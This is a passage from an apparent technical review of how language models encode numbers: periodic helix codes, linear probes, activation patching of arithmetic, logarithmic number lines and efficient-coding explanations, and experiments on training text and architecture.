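
If Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide, so a classifier cannot use them to separate the classes. This is the reasoning behind the first part of the theorem, but Fu and colleagues state that part for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 lie at −3, 0, 3 and 0 on a line. The even and odd numbers both average 0, but the rule "even if above 1.5" is right for three of the four. Logistic regression, the probe they used, would not find this rule, because its training loss is lowest at zero weights when the class averages coincide.

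For the second part, they construct an embedding with a single coordinate:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋

For T = 10, the numbers cluster by last digit, in order from 0 to 9, if B is tiny, so a linear classifier can separate the last digits perfectly. If B is more than 9 times A, the numbers lie along the line in their usual order, and their last digits cycle repeatedly from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can cut a line into at most ten intervals, each with one label. Only about one number in ten within a long interval has the last digit given by the interval's label, so the best possible accuracy for 1,000 numbers is 10.9%. Changing B shifts all the class averages equally, so Φ₁₀ stays the same.

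This construction proves that power at period 10 is not enough to make the last digit readable, but it does not show that the last digit can be unreadable when there is a prominent peak at that period. When B is exactly 10 times A, the formula becomes e(n) = A·n, an ordinary number line. It has some power at period 10, as the first table shows for 0 to 19, but no peak there.

Noise can produce a strong Fourier peak at period 10 even when a classifier can rarely identify the last digit. Suppose one coordinate for 1,000 numbers contains a wave of period 10 with a standard deviation of 0.2, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected power at period 10 is 21 times the background, because the Fourier transform pools all 1,000 numbers and the noise mostly cancels out. A classifier has to predict each number's last digit from a single value of this coordinate, so it would get only about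 12% right. More coordinates would help if their noise were independent, but not if they all shared the same noise.

Fu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10, but its κ for the last digit was at chance, while the transformer's was 85, or about 87% of last digits correct. The ratio of the variance between last-digit classes to the variance within them, measured along the direction that best separates the classes, was about 100 times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit varied so much in the relevant directions that the classes overlapped.

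In well-trained language models, the peaks usually do come with readable remainders. The table gives κ for the token embeddings of five pretrained models.

| Model | Parameters | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
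| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The GPT-2 XL scores support Zhou and colleagues' interpretation of the peaks in that model, which the spectrum alone could not do. The columns for 3 and 7 are more surprising, because the last digit alone does not determine either remainder and neither period belongs to the helix. Yet the remainder mod 3 is readable in Llama-3-8B, and both remainders are readable in DeepSeek-V3. Larger models may have periodic features unrelated to base 10, in which case a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 would describe them incompletely. However, DeepSeek-V3 is the only very large model in the comparison.

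For longer numbers, up to 999,999, Fu and colleagues probed the hidden state at the last token in a middle layer. In Llama-3-8B, κ was 99.1 for mod 10, 98.5 for mod 100 and 92.1 for mod 1,000. They consider this a harder test because the model has to carry information forward from earlier tokens, but it may not be much harder for Llama. If they sampled the numbers uniformly, nine out of ten had six digits. Llama splits six-digit numbers into two three-digit tokens, so the last token already contains the remainder mod 1,000.

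Štefánik and colleagues tested directly whether the hidden state at the last token of a long number encodes the earlier tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, their probe recovered the three-digit group just before the last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the group five tokens back.

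## Which code does the model use when it computes?

A probe can read information that the model never uses. In Llama-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues recovered the approximate size of a number from every token after it, including ordinary words. But when they replaced the hidden states of such words in Mistral-7B, the model's sum hardly changed. The information was apparently left over from earlier processing.

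Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. Suppose a researcher runs a model on 47 + 38 and stores the hidden state at 47. The researcher then runs the model on 12 + 38, but replaces the hidden state at 12 with the stored one. If the answer changes from 50 to 85, later layers must use something in that hidden state.

To test whether a code is sufficient, the researcher inserts a reconstruction that contains only what the code describes and checks whether the answer still changes to 85. Ablation tests whether the code is necessary by removing it from an otherwise normal run and checking whether the model fails.

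### The Clock algorithm on one sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models add numbers by adding angles on the circles of their helix. They call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the sum 47 + 38 would proceed as follows:

1. GPT-J represents 47 and 38 as points on the helix, each at its own token. On the circle of period 10, 47 is at 252° and 38 is at 288°.
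2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both points to the last token of the prompt.
3. The MLPs in layers 14–18 combine them into the point for 85. On the circle of period 10, 252° + 288° = 540°, which is the same position as 180° and corresponds to a last digit of 5.
4. The MLPs in layers 19–27, with a few attention heads, turn this point into scores for the possible answers.

| Period | Angle of 47 | Angle of 38 | Combined angle | Meaning |
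|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Last digit 5 |
| 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306° | 85 or 185 |

The circles cannot distinguish 85 from 185, and sums of two numbers below 100 can reach 198. The straight component of the helix could distinguish such pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found neurons whose effect on the answer scores had a period of about 200, which would distinguish them too.

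The third step is the difficult one, because adding two vectors does not add their angles. The sum of the vectors at 252° and 288° points to 270°, halfway between them. To reach 540°, a model could multiply coordinates, using the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something like this, but they could not isolate the calculation. A model could also double the halfway angle, as some small networks do in an alternative procedure called the Pizza algorithm.

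The evidence is better for what enters and leaves this step. At some layers, a reconstruction of the last token's hidden state from the nine functions of the helix for a + b worked better than one from 27 principal components. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to solve 80% of the problems. The inputs to these neurons varied with a + b mostly at periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing the inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

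In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for a + b reproduced less of the last token's effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because its MLPs have a different design.

They also examined why GPT-J's wrong answers are so often 10 too low or too high. If GPT-J were failing to carry, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference, and instead attribute the errors to the final step, where GPT-J scores possible answers. These scores rise and fall with period 10, so when the right answer is 85, 75 and 95 also score highly.

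### How much of the helix addition needs

Kantamneni and Tegmark scored each patch by how much it raised the logit of the right answer compared with the unpatched run. The table gives the scores at GPT-J's best layer for each method. The helix, PCA and polynomial reconstructions each had nine dimensions or terms, and the circles had eight.

| Task | Whole state | Helix | Circles alone | PCA | Polynomial |
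|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole hidden state, while the polynomial had 37%. A polynomial of degree nine can fit almost any smooth curve between 0 and 99, including a straight line, a logarithm and the circle of period 100, but not the circles with shorter periods. Its low score is therefore good evidence that GPT-J needs more than a number's size to add, whether it represents size on a linear, logarithmic or other scale.

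Dropping the straight component from the helix lowered the score by only 0.38, less than 5% of the whole-state effect, so this component is evidently almost redundant once the circles are present. Addition could still use size without it, because the circle of period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position. Long periods also mattered in Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiment on GPT-2-XL.

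The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it probably misses some structure that the model uses for these tasks. In integer division, the polynomial matched the helix and beat the circles alone. This makes sense because every number from 45 to 49 gives 9 when divided by 5, so the approximate size is often enough.

The scores for a mod 2 show a weakness of the measure. A degree-nine polynomial can hardly distinguish even from odd numbers over this range, yet it scored 0.88. The patch may have raised the right answer's logit just by removing evidence for the wrong one. Removing the wrong number cannot explain the high scores for addition, because a helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no useful effect on that task.

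Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix directions from GPT-J's hidden states. This impaired the model's ability to add about as much as removing the entire hidden state, so the directions seem to be necessary as well as sufficient. But the test removes everything that lies along those directions, including any logarithmic trend that overlaps with the helix's linear component.

### Patching digits and pushing along a probe direction

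Zhu and colleagues patched individual digits in Mistral-7B, which has one token per digit. They asked the model for the sum of 5678 and 1234 and replaced the layer-8 hidden state at one digit with the corresponding state from 9999.

| Digit patched | Model's answer | Equivalent sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
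| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

Each patch changed only that digit's contribution. The result for the last digit is the most informative, because a probe can read the approximate size of the whole number from that token. If Mistral used this size when adding, replacing 5678's final hidden state with that of 9999 should have changed the answer by far more than 1. Mistral seems instead to collect each digit from its own token. (In the earliest layers, patching the last digit had a larger effect than expected, which Zhu and colleagues could not explain.)

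They also tried to change the answer by pushing Mistral's hidden states along the direction of a probe that predicted the logarithm of the model's own answer. For every token Mistral generated, they added a vector of length 2 in this direction to six consecutive layers. When they used layers 14–19, the answer rose in 73% of 1,000 problems, well above the rate for a baseline that pushed each hidden state along its own direction.

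This criterion is weak because any larger number counts as a success. In one example, the push changed 6,455 to 12,515, but 6,456 would also have counted. Replacing each answer with the answer to another randomly chosen problem would succeed about half the time. Still, the push probably does more than disrupt the model, because pushing in the opposite direction lowered the answers, with a similar pattern across layers.

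In a stricter test, Zhu and colleagues changed the hidden state by adding a vector calculated to make the probe output a specific new value, but Mistral still gave its original answer. They suggest that adding a vector takes the hidden state outside its normal range. The vector may also have been too small, because their formula gives the shortest one that changes the probe's output to the new value, whereas a real change of number also moves the hidden state in many other directions. The probe direction therefore has some influence on the size of the answer but does not control it precisely.

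### Newer interventions on addition

Later studies support a causal role for periodic codes in Llama, but not in every model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with cyclic concepts such as weekdays and months, and traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which use Fourier features to compute the sum. Steering the model along these features moved its answers towards chosen targets, but only when the intervention was strong, so other components probably contribute too.

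*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma4-12B, a larger and more recent model that accepts images as well as text. The study used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a small set of directions in the hidden state. If the method succeeds, exchanging two problems' coordinates along these directions also exchanges the model's answers to them.

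They then ranked the learned directions by how closely they matched Fourier features. In Llama, the 11 closest directions recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 closest recovered about 23% and the other 11 about 7%. Only the two groups together produced the full effect.

The comparison favours Llama somewhat, because 11 directions made up more than two-thirds of its set but only half of Gemma's. The 84% also does not come entirely from periodic features, since even in Llama about 87% of the squared length of these directions lay outside the Fourier subspace on average. Steering along the Fourier features themselves is a more direct test. It made the intended number the top answer in 52% of cases in Llama but only about 5% in Gemma, which is roughly chance level.

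Tokenization may account for some of the difference. Llama writes an answer such as 52 as one token, while Gemma writes the 5 and then the 2. Juan and colleagues found that Gemma already holds information about the second digit when it writes the first. They swapped numbers that shared a first digit, changing only directions that do not affect the choice of the current digit. The first digit stayed the same, but the second changed to that of the other number in 77.6% of cases.

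The directions in Gemma also depended on whether the problem was presented as text or as an image. When Juan and colleagues used directions learned from text on images of the same kind of problem, or the reverse, they recovered 53% of the normal effect on average. Rotating and rescaling the exchanged differences raised this to 91%. The representations for text and images therefore share much of their geometry but lie along different directions.

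Stronger evidence for periodic codes comes from models trained only on modular arithmetic. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested the five strongest Fourier components in such models, both by removing them and by keeping only them, and concluded that the models use them. But the answers in modular arithmetic are periodic, so this finding may not apply to ordinary addition.

### Comparing numbers

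Cacioli tested whether models use logarithmic size for rough comparisons, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. In 200 comparison prompts, he shifted hidden states along the direction of his probe for log n and, as a control, along ten random directions.

In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the logarithmic direction had 4.07 times the effect of random directions. In layer 23, where the distances showed the strongest logarithmic pattern, it had only 1.22 times their effect. He concludes that the model uses the early representation to compare numbers and that the clearer pattern in the later layer plays no causal role.

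The effect was small even in layer 5, where the probability of an answer changed by 0.028 on average. Random directions are also a weak control, since most directions in a 4,096-dimensional space probably have little to do with numbers. Infinitely many other directions would also fit the 26 numbers perfectly, though the first principal component's correlation with log n makes the chosen logarithmic direction more plausible.

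His paper gives the effect in layer 23 as 0.001 in the table but 0.011 in the text. The text is more likely to be right, because dividing 0.011 by 0.009, the effect of random directions, gives the reported ratio of 1.22. If so, the effect in layer 23 was about 40% of that in layer 5, which is not negligible, although random directions had nearly as large an effect.

The weak result in the later layer may also be due to timing. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Mistral, patching a number's own tokens had little effect after layer 20, because the model had already used them. If Cacioli's intervention acted on the numbers' own tokens, it could have come too late to affect the comparison, and the weak result would not show that the model did not use logarithmic size earlier.

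In Mistral, the logarithmic direction had 2.85 times the effect of random directions in layer 13 and 2.29 times in layer 22, but the absolute effects were only 0.011 and 0.001. The preregistered test, on pairs of ordinary numerals, failed in both models. Both models already answered these prompts correctly almost every time, so an intervention had little room to show an effect.

Hindupur and colleagues provide a more detailed account of comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked it for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The hidden states lay on a curve, but exchanging their coordinates along a single direction was enough to influence the answer. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's position along this direction to the second number's token. There the model holds the sum

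x = v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂)

where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that may be curved.

Neurons in layer 14 compare numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into a judgement that works over the whole range. The model stores which number is larger rather than its value. When Hindupur and colleagues patched hidden states from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered with the first number, 3.

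The experiment by Hindupur and colleagues does not establish how the sizes are spaced, or even that the direction represents the whole number. The two numbers in each main test had different first digits, so Qwen could have chosen correctly using a code for the tens digit alone. They also acknowledge that their interventions show the direction is sufficient for the comparison, but not that it is necessary, since Qwen may have other ways to compare the numbers.

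The clearest causal evidence for logarithmic variables comes from comparisons of quantities with units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) used DAS on metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. To compare 3 km with 500 m, a model could add the difference between the logarithms of the numbers to the difference between the logarithms of the units:

(log₁₀ 3 − log₁₀ 500) + (log₁₀ 1,000 − log₁₀ 1) ≈ −2.22 + 3 = 0.78

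The result is positive, so 3 km is longer. Swapping these two differences between problems steered the answers more reliably than swapping the logarithms of the full quantities, or the original numbers and units. However, converting units requires multiplication, which favours logarithms, so the model might not use them to compare two plain numbers.

### Exact and approximate tasks

There is fairly strong evidence that GPT-J and Llama use periodic codes for exact arithmetic, although addition also uses coarse information about size. The evidence that models use a compressed code for rough comparison is weaker. A model can find the larger of two numbers from any code that keeps them in order, whether it spaces them evenly or logarithmically. Spacing matters only when the code is noisy, because noise makes numbers that lie close together in the code harder to distinguish. Most of the interventions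 on comparison did not test whether spacing mattered.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) found a similar division between comparison and modular addition in models trained on synthetic tasks. On the comparison task, swapping a hidden state's position along one direction in the first layer changed the answer as predicted in 96% of cases. For modular addition, the researchers only measured whether Fourier components were present, not whether changing them would change the answer.

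The code a model uses is probably better predicted by whether a small change in the number changes the answer than by whether the answer is exact. Integer division by 5 has an exact answer, yet a smooth code for size worked as well as the helix. Comparison can require fine detail, because a noisy and strongly compressed code would often fail to separate two large numbers that differ only in the last digit.

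A model may also use both kinds of information in a single calculation. When Gemma4-12B multiplied numbers, Juan and colleagues could read the approximate size of the product from layers where a probe for the exact product still performed poorly. The right product was often among the probe's top candidates before it ranked first. This suggests that Gemma narrows down the answer before fixing its exact value, but the evidence comes from probes, which did not test whether the exact product depends on the earlier estimate.

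## Why would training produce compressed and periodic codes?

Language models are trained to predict the next token, an objective that does not specify that numbers be represented on lines or circles. Explanations of compressed codes usually start from how often numbers of different sizes occur in text, and those of periodic codes also draw on the words around numbers and how tokenizers split numbers.

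### How often numbers appear in text

Cacioli counted 6,046,515 mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He fitted the power law f(n) = C·n^(−α) to the frequencies and found α = 0.773. Under this law, a number ten times as large is about a sixth as common, compared with a tenth under a 1/n law (α = 1).

The fitted power law is only approximate. Cacioli also reports that the leading digits were within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, which predicts that 30% of numbers begin with 1. But an exact power law with exponent 0.773 would give only about 26% over this range. If both results describe the same mentions, some numbers beginning with 1 (perhaps 1, 10 and 100) must be more common than the fitted law predicts. The exponent may also mostly describe three-digit numbers, which make up 90% of the integers in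 the range.

*Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web* reports a similar mixture in earlier counts of web pages. No single power law fits the frequencies of all natural numbers, because the overall curve combines several kinds of number with different exponents. Powers of ten were very common. A review of numeracy research, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), also describes training text as dominated by small integers, round numbers and common dates.

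### From frequency to spacing

Suppose a model has a line of fixed length for representing numbers, and noise blurs every position equally. A position then conveys the most information if the model uses all parts of the line equally often, so common numbers need more room than rare ones. If F(n) is the position of n, the distance between neighbouring numbers should be proportional to their frequency:

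F′(n) ∝ f(n)

F(n) is then the cumulative distribution, the share of all mentions that belong to numbers up to n. Neuroscientists call this kind of argument efficient coding. For a 1/n law, adding up the frequencies gives ln n, so the code is logarithmic. For other exponents it gives

F(n) ∝ (n^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.773, this is a power code with a Stevens exponent of about 0.23. The distance from 1 to 10 is 10^0.23 − 1, or about 0.70, the distance from 10 to 100 is about 1.19, and the distance from 100 to 1,000 is about 2.01. Each interval is about 1.7 times as long as the one before, whereas a logarithmic code would make them equal.

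Cacioli's fitted Stevens exponent was about 0.01, which makes each tenfold range only 2% longer on the fitted scale than the one before it. The models he tested therefore compress numbers more than this version of the theory predicts from his frequency count. If a limit on his parameter search affected the fit, the actual compression is stronger than the exponent suggests.

He argues that the deviation from α = 1 does not matter, because any exponent from 0.5 to 1.5 gives approximately logarithmic compression. The table gives the distances implied by the cumulative distribution for exponents in that range, scaled so that the distance from 1 to 10 is 1.

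| Frequency exponent α | Code | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | Share of the line above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^0.5 | 3.16 | 10 | 71% |
| 0.77 | n^0.23 | 1.70 | 2.88 | 52% |
| 1 | log n | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1.5 | −n^(−0.5) | 0.32 | 0.10 | 7% |

At one end of the range, three-digit numbers get ten times as much room as one-digit numbers, and at the other end they get a tenth as much, so calling both approximately logarithmic seems too generous. The measured exponent gives a code closer to logarithmic. On Cacioli's 26 numbers, a logarithm accounts for about 95% of the variance of n^0.23, so his comparison with a linear code would favour the logarithm even if the models followed the predicted power code exactly.

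The scaling rate indices that AlQuabeh and colleagues found with PCA, from 0.54 to 1.33, would require frequency exponents from about 1.27 down to 0.88. An exponent of 0.773 would give an index of 1.69, higher than in any of their six models. However, OpenWebText may differ from those models' training text.

### Other objectives give other codes

The theory Cacioli cites comes from Ganguli and Simoncelli's *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations* (2014), and they had set out its mathematics in *Implicit embedding of prior probabilities in optimally efficient neural populations* (2012). In the theory, N neurons together produce R spikes per second, and each neuron responds most strongly to one value of a stimulus. The theory addresses how densely these preferred values should be packed.

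The predicted code depends on what the population optimises. To maximise information about the stimulus, the density of neurons should be proportional to frequency, which gives the cumulative code above. To minimise the average squared discrimination threshold (the smallest difference the population can detect), the density should be proportional to the square root of frequency. With the measured exponent of 0.773, this second objective gives a code that grows as n^0.61. Even the ideal 1/n frequency law would then give n^0.5 rather than a logarithm.

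The second objective also changes how strongly the neurons fire, which affects the thresholds. Measuring distance by the number of detectable steps between two numbers gives a code of n^0.81 for the measured frequencies, which is close to equal spacing.

Ganguli and Simoncelli show that the optimal density of neurons can be proportional to frequency raised to any power above one third, depending on the objective. With Cacioli's frequencies, this could produce any power code with an exponent below about 0.74. A logarithmic code would require raising frequency to the power 1.29, but there is no independent reason to think that language models optimise the corresponding objective.

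Next-token training minimises prediction error; it does not directly maximise the information that hidden states carry about number size. The analogy between the two is still reasonable because common numbers contribute more to the total loss and so have more influence on what the model learns, but it does not determine an exponent.

Cacioli offers two explanations for why models compress numbers more strongly than human senses compress their stimuli. Models have no metabolic limits, and they have to fit number size into hidden states that also carry everything else about a token. Neither explanation follows from the theory as Ganguli and Simoncelli state it. In their solutions, N and R only scale the whole code up or down, so lowering either makes every number harder to distinguish but leaves the relative spacing unchanged.

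Unequal noise might explain the discrepancy better. In his follow-up, Cacioli found that the variation between sentences along the first principal component fell as n^(−0.17) to n^(−0.42). Under a logarithmic code, the gap between neighbours shrinks as 1/n. If the noise shrinks as n^(−0.23), the gap relative to the noise shrinks as n^(−0.77), just as frequency does, and logarithmic spacing could then be efficient.

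This defence of the explanation is speculative, because the measured range is wide and variation between a few sentences may not be the noise that limits the model. Cacioli also found that the variation correlated with log frequency at 0.83–0.85, but the common numbers among his 26 are mostly the small ones, so the correlation does not show whether frequency or size matters. It is still surprising that the more common numbers varied more, because *Numeracy in Large Language Models* argues that rare numerals should have noisier embeddings, since the model learns them from fewer examples.

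### Do different corpora produce different number lines?

Cacioli measured only one corpus, so he could not test whether changing the number frequencies would change the code. In a study for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Awad and colleagues counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appears in four documented training corpora and fitted a power law to each corpus. They then measured the number lines of nine models trained on those corpora.

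Compression was weaker in models trained on relatively more large integers, which is the direction efficient coding predicts. Models with less compressed number lines also compared numbers more accurately, judging by the probabilities they gave to the possible answers. That would make sense if noise is the main obstacle to accurate comparison.

However, the nine models provide only four separate values of the frequency law's exponent, because models trained on the same corpus share the same law. Four corpora would fall in exactly the predicted order by chance one time in 24. A corpus with more large integers may also contain more code, tables or mathematics, any of which could affect both the number line and the accuracy of comparisons. Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational.

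A stricter test would check the size of the effect as well as its direction. If the code is the cumulative distribution, the scaling rate index should be 10^(1−α), which is about 1.58 for a corpus with α = 0.8 and 1 for a corpus with α = 1.

The size of the effect could also help rule out a simpler explanation of compression, that the model stores the logarithm of each number token's base rate. A language model turns its logits into probabilities with an exponential function, so two tokens' logits must differ by the logarithm of their probability ratio. A model that stores base rates in this form has a direction that follows log f(n). Under a power law, this direction is exactly logarithmic for every value of α, because α changes only its scale. This would explain Cacioli's exponent of 0.01 better than the cumulative distribution does. Zhou, Fu and colleagues also state in *FoNE* that the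 embeddings of number tokens mainly reflect their frequency in text.

But base rates alone would give an index of 1 in every corpus, whereas Awad and colleagues found that it varies. Base rates also explain less in models such as Mistral, where 300 has no token of its own and so no single base rate to store. A controlled experiment could separate the two accounts by training otherwise identical models on text with different proportions of large numbers. Nobody appears to have measured spacing in this way.

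### Waves from words that appear together

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) studies which words occur near each other. It starts with a matrix M whose entries measure how much more often two words appear together than their separate frequencies would predict. Older word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn the strongest patterns in this matrix (its leading eigenvectors).

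Take the twelve months. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, M has the same form wherever one starts counting. Multiplying it by a wave then gives back the same wave at a different strength:

Σⱼ C(i − j)·e^(ikj) = e^(iki)·Σ_d C(d)·e^(−ikd)

Here C(d) is the entry for two months d steps apart, and k is the frequency of the wave. The patterns the embedding model learns are therefore waves. The longest wave gives each month a sine and a cosine coordinate, which places the months on a circle. Karkada and colleagues found this geometry in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in a large language model.

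Historical years and number lines have two ends instead of wrapping around. The theory still gives sines and cosines for such sequences, but the longest wave puts the items in order along a curve and shorter waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can recover the year from these waves, and its estimate gets more precise as it uses more of them, so a linear readout doesn't need a dedicated direction for the value.

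The theory does not by itself produce the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. For calendar and historical time, Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. With that pattern, waves weaken smoothly as their periods get shorter, with no peak at period 10. To produce that peak, numbers ten apart would have to appear together unusually often. Round numbers probably do, since people often write ranges such as 20 to 30, but treating round numbers differently from other numbers breaks the symmetry that the theory assumes.

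The same mathematics suggests another possible source of logarithmic compression. If people mention numbers together according to their ratio, so that 10 appears with 20 about as often (relative to their frequencies) as 100 with 200, then the symmetry holds for log n instead of n. With exponential decay, the squared distance between two embeddings would be proportional to

1 − exp(−|log m − log n|/σ)

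where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls. With σ = 1, this is the same formula that Marjieh and colleagues used for numerical distance when they modelled similarity ratings. The frequencies of individual numbers cancel out of M, so this explanation does not need a 1/n law at all. Researchers could test it by counting pairs of numbers in text.

Karkada and colleagues also found that the geometry remains when they remove every sentence in which two months appear together. The use of many other words varies with the season, so how often they appear with each month still indicates that month's place in the year. A similar effect may apply to numbers, because the surrounding text often indicates what kind of quantity they describe.

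### What the training text has to contain

Fu and colleagues tested more directly where periodic codes come from, by changing the training text and retraining the model. They trained each model, with about 300 million parameters, on about 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They checked whether the embeddings of the integers from 0 to 999 had Fourier peaks and whether each integer's last digit could be read from its embedding.

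In some runs, Fu and colleagues limited the context available to the model. They either cut the text into short windows or left it intact but blocked attention between segments that each held at most one, two or eight numbers. In other runs, they replaced the numbers in each passage with a sequence of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, or replaced every number with a random one drawn according to the original frequencies.

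All the versions had nearly the same Fourier peaks. The table gives Cohen's κ for the last digit, where 0 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

| Training text | κ for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | 45.0 |
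| 2-token windows | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers moved to other passages | 28.8 |
| Random numbers with the original frequencies | about 0 |

Random replacement kept the frequency of every number but removed all other information about it. Frequency alone can therefore produce a periodic spectrum, but not a usable code for the last digit.

The model can learn such a code partly from words and partly from other numbers. With one number per segment, no two numbers appeared together, yet κ still reached 45.0. When Fu and colleagues moved runs of numbers to unrelated passages, the model could learn only from the order of the numbers, and κ was 28.8. Neither source alone produced a κ close to that of the original text.

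How much each source contributes is harder to judge, because short windows and blocked attention also remove information that helps the model learn language in general. Some of the decline may therefore have little to do with numbers.

With the original text, κ was 96.1 for mod 2 and 85.4 for mod 10, but only 63.5 for mod 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder mod 5. A linear classifier for mod 5 has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, but those digits lie on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. The classifier therefore needs a separate component of period 5, which may have been weaker in these models. For mod 3, 7 and 9, κ stayed near chance.

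### Architecture and optimiser

The same text can produce different codes in different networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, with each of two optimisers, the rules that update a network's weights during training. All six combinations had similar Fourier peaks. The table gives κ for mod 10.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
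| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Muon worked better for two of the architectures and AdamW for the third, so neither optimiser is generally better at producing readable digits. Of two word-embedding methods trained on the same text, word2vec reached 29.3 and PPMI, which is based on co-occurrence counts, reached 27.1.

The last digits of numbers could not be read from the LSTM's representations despite their strong peaks, and reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 did not help. Adding residual connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output, raised κ to 39 for mod 10 and 85 for mod 2. Among numbers with the same last digit, the ratio between the largest and smallest components of variation also fell from 8,569 to 1,048, so less of the periodic signal was lost in a few very noisy directions. Transformers already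 have residual connections, but these cannot be their only advantage, since the modified LSTM still fell well short of the transformer.

In the transformer, peaks and readable digits developed gradually during training. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the trained models on addition. The model trained on the original text learned much faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. This is consistent with readable digits helping with arithmetic, but the random replacement also removed everything else that text can teach about numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the digits.

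### Why addition can force a code for remainders

Periodic codes can also develop without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems. With numbers of up to nine digits, both optimisers produced sharp peaks and nearly perfect κ for mod 2, 5 and 10. With numbers of up to three digits and sums of at most 999, κ stayed near chance, and the peaks depended on the optimiser and the random starting point.

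They attribute the difference to tokenization. Suppose a model has to add 417,865 and 256,348, and each token holds three digits. For the last token of the answer it adds 865 and 348 to get 1,213, writes 213 and carries 1. For the token before, it adds 417, 256 and the carried 1 to get 674. Every output token follows the same rule:

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) mod 1,000

The model therefore has to treat 213 and 1,213 as equivalent, which it can do by representing numbers on a circle rather than a straight line. The remainder mod 1,000 also fixes the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1,000. These models use the same vectors to represent number tokens in the input and to score them in the output, so training a model to calculate remainders directly changes its embeddings.

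If every number and every sum is a single token, no sum wraps around. For example, 417 + 256 is 673 under ordinary addition, addition mod 1,000 and addition mod 1,111. A model can therefore solve the problem with many codes, including a number line.

One of the two AdamW runs on short numbers learned to solve new problems, even though κ was near chance in all the short-number runs. Addition evidently does not require embeddings with a readable last digit. The other AdamW run never generalised, and a network that has only memorised its training problems would gain little from developing any number code.

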